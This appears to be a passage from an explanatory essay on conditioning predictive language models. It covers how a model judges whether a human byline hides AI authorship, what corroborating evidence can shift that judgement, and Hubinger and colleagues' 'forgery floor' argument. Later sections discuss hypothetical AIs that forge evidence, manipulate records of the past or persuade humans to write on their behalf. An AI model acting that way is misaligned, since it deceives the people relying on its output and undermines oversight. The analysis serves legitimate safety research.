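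A model's own estimate of how often human bylines cover AI-written work may differ from every figure in these studies, partly because its training data ends before the present. Anthropic wrote that Claude was at first sceptical of a mathematical result it had found by August 2026. The company tentatively suggested that Claude had learned from its training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. A base model with similarly outdated beliefs would underestimate how often an AI can produce outstanding work, and would too readily treat a human byline as accurate.

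Publicity can push the estimate the other way. Druckenmiller's op-ed is one text that many people wrote about, while most ghostwritten columns attract no comment. Some of the accusations in the training data are also wrong or unproven. Critics accused the winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, but the author was later cleared of misconduct. In November 2026, Pangram rated over 70% of a *New York Times* essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert as AI text. Alpert denies using AI, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*.

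Developers can also change the rate when they prepare the data. If they use a detector to remove AI-written text, it will catch most of the obvious cases and leave the ones it can't recognize, such as Blanchard's feature in *Wired*, under their human bylines. The model would then learn that AIs seldom write under human names, and the AI texts left in its training data would be the most convincing ones.

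## Evidence that ties a text to a human author

A prompter can't change how often AIs write under human names, but can add *corroborating evidence*, meaning anything in the conditional beyond the byline that makes a human author more probable. For Ines Corbett's extraordinary article, the illustrative odds were about ten to one in favour of an AI, a probability of 91%. Bringing that down to 1% means moving the odds to one in 99:

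> required likelihood ratio = (odds of an AI before) / (odds of an AI after)
>
> = (1,000 / 98) / (1 / 99) ≈ 1,010

The evidence therefore has to be about 1,000 times more likely if Corbett wrote the article than if an AI did. In the example, 1,000 AI-written articles and 98 of Corbett's reached the standard. Evidence this strong would exist for all 98 of hers and only one of the AI-written articles.

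The required ratio is an average over different kinds of AI author. In the earlier numbers, 750 of the 1,000 AI articles were ghostwritten for Corbett, 200 had fabricated bylines and 50 were impersonations. For a piece of evidence e:

> p(e | AI) = 0.75 × p(e | ghostwriting) + 0.20 × p(e | fabricated byline) + 0.05 × p(e | impersonation)

Suppose e is Corbett's statement that the article is hers. She would say the same about a ghostwritten article, so even if the statement rules out fabrication and impersonation, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.3, and the probability of an AI author falls only from 91% to 88%. Much of what people normally accept as proof of authorship has the same weakness.

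A prompter can type "first published in 2014" above an article whether or not it is true, so a base model can give the line only as much weight as such lines deserve in its training data. The probes described earlier can show whether the line has changed the model's guess about the author.

### Dates, web addresses and reviews

The best evidence available is a publication date from before capable AI existed, because it counts equally against AI ghostwriting, impersonation and fabrication. Showing that the date is real can be hard, but a date that other people recorded at the time is much harder to fake than one on a web page. For example, a library might hold the printed issue, or a 2015 article might cite the text.

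An early date can also backfire when the article is extraordinary. If Corbett had settled a decades-old question in 2014, other arborists would have cited her ever since. The model's training data contains no such citations, so the model may treat the date as false.

A genuine address on the magazine's website rules out most parodies and most sites that fill their pages automatically, because an editor had to approve the article. It doesn't rule out a fabricated author who fools the editor, as Margaux Blanchard fooled *Wired*, or an article posted by someone who broke into the site. The address is almost no evidence against ghostwriting, since a ghostwritten article would have the same address.

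Independent reviews mostly show that a document is serious. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing the model that a textbook was online on several days, that it didn't first appear on April 1st, and that other people published technical analyses and news reports about it. These details make it less likely that the textbook is a joke or a story. But a review is evidence of authorship only if the reviewer saw some of the work, such as another arborist who helped dig up the roots. Even then, whoever typed the article into the prompt could have typed the review too.

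### Who signed and who wrote

A person makes a digital signature by combining a text with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding the secret key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show who wrote the text, because Corbett can sign an AI's article as easily as her own. Her signature would rule out impersonators and invented authors, unless they had stolen her key or registered a key in her name. Those cases bring the probability of an AI author down to 88%.

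Hubinger and colleagues propose including cryptographically signed statements in which alignment researchers agree that a textbook contains a valid solution. Such statements would be good evidence that the solution is valid, but they wouldn't show that a human wrote it, since an AI could also produce a valid solution. A signed statement from a colleague that she watched Corbett do the research would be evidence of authorship. However, the signature guarantees only that she made the statement, and she could still be lying or have seen only part of the work.

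A prompter who invents evidence can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, but a capable enough model might be able to check the signature and find it false. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about any property of the world that is easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. The prompter can leave the signature out and let the model fill the gap with whatever is most plausible. But Hubinger and colleagues worry that a document may look like a prompt because it lacks exactly the details that are hard to fake.

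### Drafts and working notes

If Corbett did the work, she probably has a field notebook, photographs of roots and a few abandoned openings. Many ghostwritten articles have no such material. But an AI can write convincing drafts after the fact, so records made during the writing are better evidence than a folder of old versions.

One such record is the timing of keystrokes. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) observes that people pause longer before difficult passages when composing, but type at a steadier pace when copying. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, measures this as the rank correlation between how complex each piece of text is and how long the writer paused before typing it. Typical values are given as 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. The two ranges come largely from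 different datasets, so some of the gap may reflect different people and tasks.

A simple classifier using seven timing features, tested on data from 4,971 writers, reached an AUC of 0.83 in distinguishing genuine writing from copying and several kinds of forgery. Given one genuine and one forged session, it would score the genuine one higher 83% of the time. If we assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts a tenth of the forged sessions would accept about half of the genuine ones. Passing that threshold would therefore give a likelihood ratio of about five, which is useful evidence but far below 1,000.

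Earlier work by Condrey found that forged timing could almost always defeat simpler tests of who is typing. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) argues that pauses tied to the content are much harder to fake. A person retyping AI text remains a difficult case, according to the paper, because the typist is human and only the difference between composing and copying can reveal the copying. If Corbett takes a diagnosis from an AI and explains it in her own words, even that difference disappears, because she is composing and her keystrokes would show it.

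Published articles hardly ever come with typing records, so a base model has had little opportunity to learn how to infer authorship from such records.

### An author on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to explain their work on camera. Under STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2027, all listed authors must be human and must disclose any substantive use of AI. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, the recording should run 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one listed author presenting the work. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but not to generate the presentation. A paper without a video by the deadline counts as withdrawn.

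The committee's reason, given in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. Its main worry about talks is that speakers won't be able to answer basic questions. The rule therefore tests whether an author understands the result, not whether AI wrote the paper, and the same policy lets authors, committee members and reviewers use language models. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could presumably give an excellent talk about their 3SUM algorithm, even though they credit Claude with discovering it.

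A good video makes an invented author unlikely, unless somebody faked the recording. But authors had two weeks between the paper deadline and the video deadline, enough time for an expert to study an AI's proof. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, which would come to roughly 700 hours of video. Reviewers don't have to watch any of it, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The videos stay private, so a base model is unlikely to train on them. At most, it can learn that papers submitted to STOC in 2027 came with a video.

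Live questioning can give stronger evidence of authorship. The examination system in *Explain Your Code* (2026) questions programming students about their submissions and rates understanding and authorship separately. A student who defends a design choice badly, but with details that only someone who had worked on the code would know, gets a low score for understanding but still counts as the likely author. One student couldn't explain a command in their own script and said they hadn't written that line. The system recorded authorship as not established and passed the case to staff.

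An interviewer could similarly ask Corbett which tree she dug up first and what she had expected to find. Such questions work best when she can't prepare. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes instructors who usually keep students from seeing their code during an interview, because a clever cheat can learn copied code quickly enough to answer questions about it. Someone recording a talk has days to prepare and faces no unexpected questions.

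Even a good oral examination may show only that students understand a text, not that they wrote it. In *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026), an instructor who added an oral defence to a written assignment was satisfied that students had to understand their critique "whether or not AI was used to write the paper".

### Certified human writing

Some organizations now certify that a text was written by people, which is what a prompter tries to convey to the model. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, owns a certification mark reading "Human Authored". According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, an author may print the mark on a book after registering the book and signing a licence agreement promising that people wrote all but a trivial amount of the text. Authors may use spelling and grammar checkers, but they may not have an AI rewrite whole sentences. The definition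 covers only the text, but the Guild considers using AI to develop characters or plot to be against the spirit of the scheme, even if the book contains no AI wording.

The Authors Guild checks the author rather than the book, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. Members are verified when they join, and everyone else has to prove their identity through an outside company, Veriff, and pay $10 per title. Each title gets a number in a public database, and authors need special permission to certify more than ten titles a year. Approved publishers can license the mark for batches of books. An author who certifies AI text breaks the licence, infringes the trademark and may be committing consumer fraud.

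The Guild's chief executive told Literary Hub that about 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026. The same article says authors submit their work for outside verification, but the Guild's own account doesn't support this. Training on such descriptions could make a model give the mark too much weight.

The identity check is good evidence against invented authors and impersonators. For ghostwriting, the mark relies on a promise backed by penalties, so its value depends on how many people would lie. Suppose the scheme covered articles, as the Guild plans, and that 30% of authors who wrote their own work would certify it, but only 3% of those who used an AI ghostwriter would. In the example, about 29 articles by Corbett and 23 by a ghostwriter would carry the mark. If the mark excluded all other kinds of AI authorship, the probability that an article had an AI author would fall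 from 91% to 43% for articles that carried it.

That is a big change for a $10 certificate, though still far from 1%. The Writers' Union of Canada launched a similar programme in November 2026. *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026) recounts that one of the first questions its organizers faced was how they would verify honest use. The post criticizes critics of such labels for wanting absolute proof. A likelihood ratio of about 13 falls far short of that, but it would be enough for many ordinary documents, where the odds of an AI author start much lower.

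Verifying a whole organization raises the same issue. Checking that a magazine exists and employs real people rules out an invented staff, but it doesn't stop the real staff from using AI. Evidence against ghostwriting would have to come from an organization that controls how its people write, for example by supervising them in a room without AI. Universities already do this in examinations, and some are adding other checks. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) found that 21 of 55 institutional policies mention oral examinations or checks on the working process.

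Supervising the writer is practical for a three-hour essay but harder for research, which takes months and requires a library, colleagues and a computer. An organization that managed to supervise research would produce the best evidence that recent work is human, but a base model would still need to see many of the organization's documents to learn that its label is reliable.

### Why agreeing evidence doesn't multiply

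If no single piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a prompter might combine several. Four independent pieces, each six times more likely if Corbett wrote the text than if someone else did, would give a ratio of 6⁴, or 1,296. But likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces are independent given the author, and one forger could produce a biography, a review, a notebook and a colleague's letter together.

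*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how additional agreeing evidence can weaken a conclusion, using the example of a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A laboratory test for British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who used an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. By the paper's formula, five positive results in a row give a 95% probability that the pot is British. Twenty in a row give only about 62%, because such a long run suggests the additive. Similarly, if one police line-up in 10,000 is biased against the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

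The same is true of the Corbett example. Suppose each supporting document accompanies 60% of her own articles and 10% of the articles written by most AIs, but one AI in 20 always forges the complete set.

| Supporting documents | Probability of an AI, treating them as independent | Probability of an AI, with one forger in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 1 | 63% | 71% |
| 2 | 22% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 80% |
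| 6 | 0.02% | 92% |

A second supporting document still makes an AI author less likely. By the sixth, the probability of an AI author has risen back to where it began, because real articles seldom come with the perfect set of supporting documents that forged ones have. A prompter should look for pieces of evidence that would each take a different forger to fake, such as a library's printed copy and a live interview, because a third enthusiastic letter adds little.

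### When the evidence looks like a prompt

An improbable collection of evidence can also make the model less likely to treat the text as a real document. A page that contains a historic discovery, three glowing reviews, a signed letter and a typing record is very rare among published documents, but less rare among stories and among prompts that people write to get good work out of language models.

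Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 100,000 is a prompt, and one prompt in 1,000 contains a collection like this. Then one document in 100 million is a prompt of this kind. If only one in a billion is a genuine publication with the same contents, the odds are ten to one that the text is a prompt. The model might then add a fourth review and never produce the article.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is to make the prompt indistinguishable from a real observation, for example by using a second model to filter out prompts that look artificial. They doubt this will work, because some properties of real observations are easier to check than to produce. The second is to get a model to predict what would follow if the text were real, even if it recognizes the text as a prompt. They find this plausible but can't say how reliably training would produce such a model.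 Even that model might treat the text as part of a database of prompts, so developers might also have to remove prompts from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to work on this anyway, since a model that only extends prompts isn't much use.

Inconsistencies can also make the whole collection read as fiction, for example if two reviews disagree about when the article appeared. A prompter could prevent them by having an AI write the supporting documents, but the model might recognize the AI's writing and take it as evidence that an AI wrote the article too.

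### The forgery floor

With a capable enough forger, even evidence that looks completely real has a limit. Let f be the probability the model gives to there already being an AI that would forge whatever the prompter conditions on. Let r be the probability of the conditional c if no such AI exists. If the forger always succeeds, then p(c | forger) = 1, and Bayes' rule gives:

> p(forger | c) = f / [ f + (1 − f) × r ]

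Since r can't be larger than 1, this probability can never fall below f, whatever the prompter adds. This is the floor that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The formula also shows when a conditional becomes dangerous. Once r is smaller than about f, the forger is the likelier explanation. For an f of one in a million:

| Probability of the conditional without a forger (r) | Probability of a forger |
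|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Corbett reaches the extraordinary standard in one article out of 10,000. If f is one in a million, asking for that article puts the probability of a forger at 1%, even before the prompt includes any letters or reviews. One in a million is not an especially cautious figure. Hubinger and colleagues note that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories have built could make f quite high by the time anyone has such a capable predictive model.

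The argument assumes perfect forgery. The AI has to know what the prompter will ask to see, be able to arrange all of it and have a reason to. Without that assumption, let s be the chance that the forger produces the right observations:

> p(forger | c) = f × s / [ f × s + (1 − f) × r ]

The danger point then falls from about f to about f × s. If f is one in a million and the forger gets everything right only once in 1,000 times, the danger point is about one in a billion.

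Arbitrary details such as street names don't help, because they lower r as much as s. Useful evidence is something a human author would ordinarily have but a forger would find difficult to produce. Paper copies of a notebook that libraries catalogued in 1998 would qualify, if the prompter had them.

### Keeping training metadata genuine

Hubinger and colleagues propose that developers commit to keeping the dates and web addresses in the training tags described earlier as genuine as they can, and make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible. The model would then be less likely to treat a date or an address as false. Users could still put invented metadata in their prompts, provided that none of it entered the training data. A model that predicts only what the training collection would contain should treat an invented date as it treats the real ones.

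Doing this properly would take a lot of work. Developers would have to check the dates and addresses of an enormous number of documents, and omit or leave unlabelled whatever they couldn't check. They would also have to keep published prompts with false labels out of all later training data. The plan also depends on how the model generalizes. If it learns to predict any text that resembles its training data, including the prompts people type, false labels in those prompts could make the real labels weaker evidence.

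Genuine metadata also leaves ghostwriting untouched, so its main value is probably that it makes early dates believable.

A stricter version would remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict such text. Hubinger and colleagues see three problems with this: a few missed documents would contradict the rule, nobody can control whether the model learns it, and a capable AI could persuade a human to write on its behalf.

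### Predicting the past

The other proposal is to have the model predict text from before capable AI existed. In the Corbett example, with the quality figures unchanged, the probability of an AI author falls below 1% if AIs write fewer than about one in 50,000 articles with such bylines. That is a safe assumption for articles from 2014, so the prompt wouldn't need any of the letters, signatures or notebooks. An earlier date also lowers the forgery floor, because the floor depends on how likely a forging AI was at that time.

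To tie a text to a human author, Hubinger and colleagues consider training a model only on old text and asking about nothing later than the present. The most obvious drawback is that a model with no text from after 2014, for example, couldn't use anything that arborists or mathematicians have learned since. It would also have less data to learn from, and users could ask only for work that was plausible in the period. To reduce the shortage of data, the researchers suggest collecting a dataset now that is large and varied enough to train good models well into the future.

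The alternative is to train on everything and then ask about a past that went differently. This keeps the knowledge but brings back the problem with Corbett's 2014 breakthrough, because the model has evidence that the event never happened. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of describing a nuclear war in 2020 to a model trained on text up to 2022. The model might predict how such a world would have developed, as the user wants. It might also infer that the text is fiction, or that an AI had manipulated the past. It could even treat its own existence as certain, so that every history it predicts leads to an AI like itself. The researchers think this approach would be very promising if a model did generalize well, since users could describe pasts in which nobody built powerful AI and have the model predict decades of human work.
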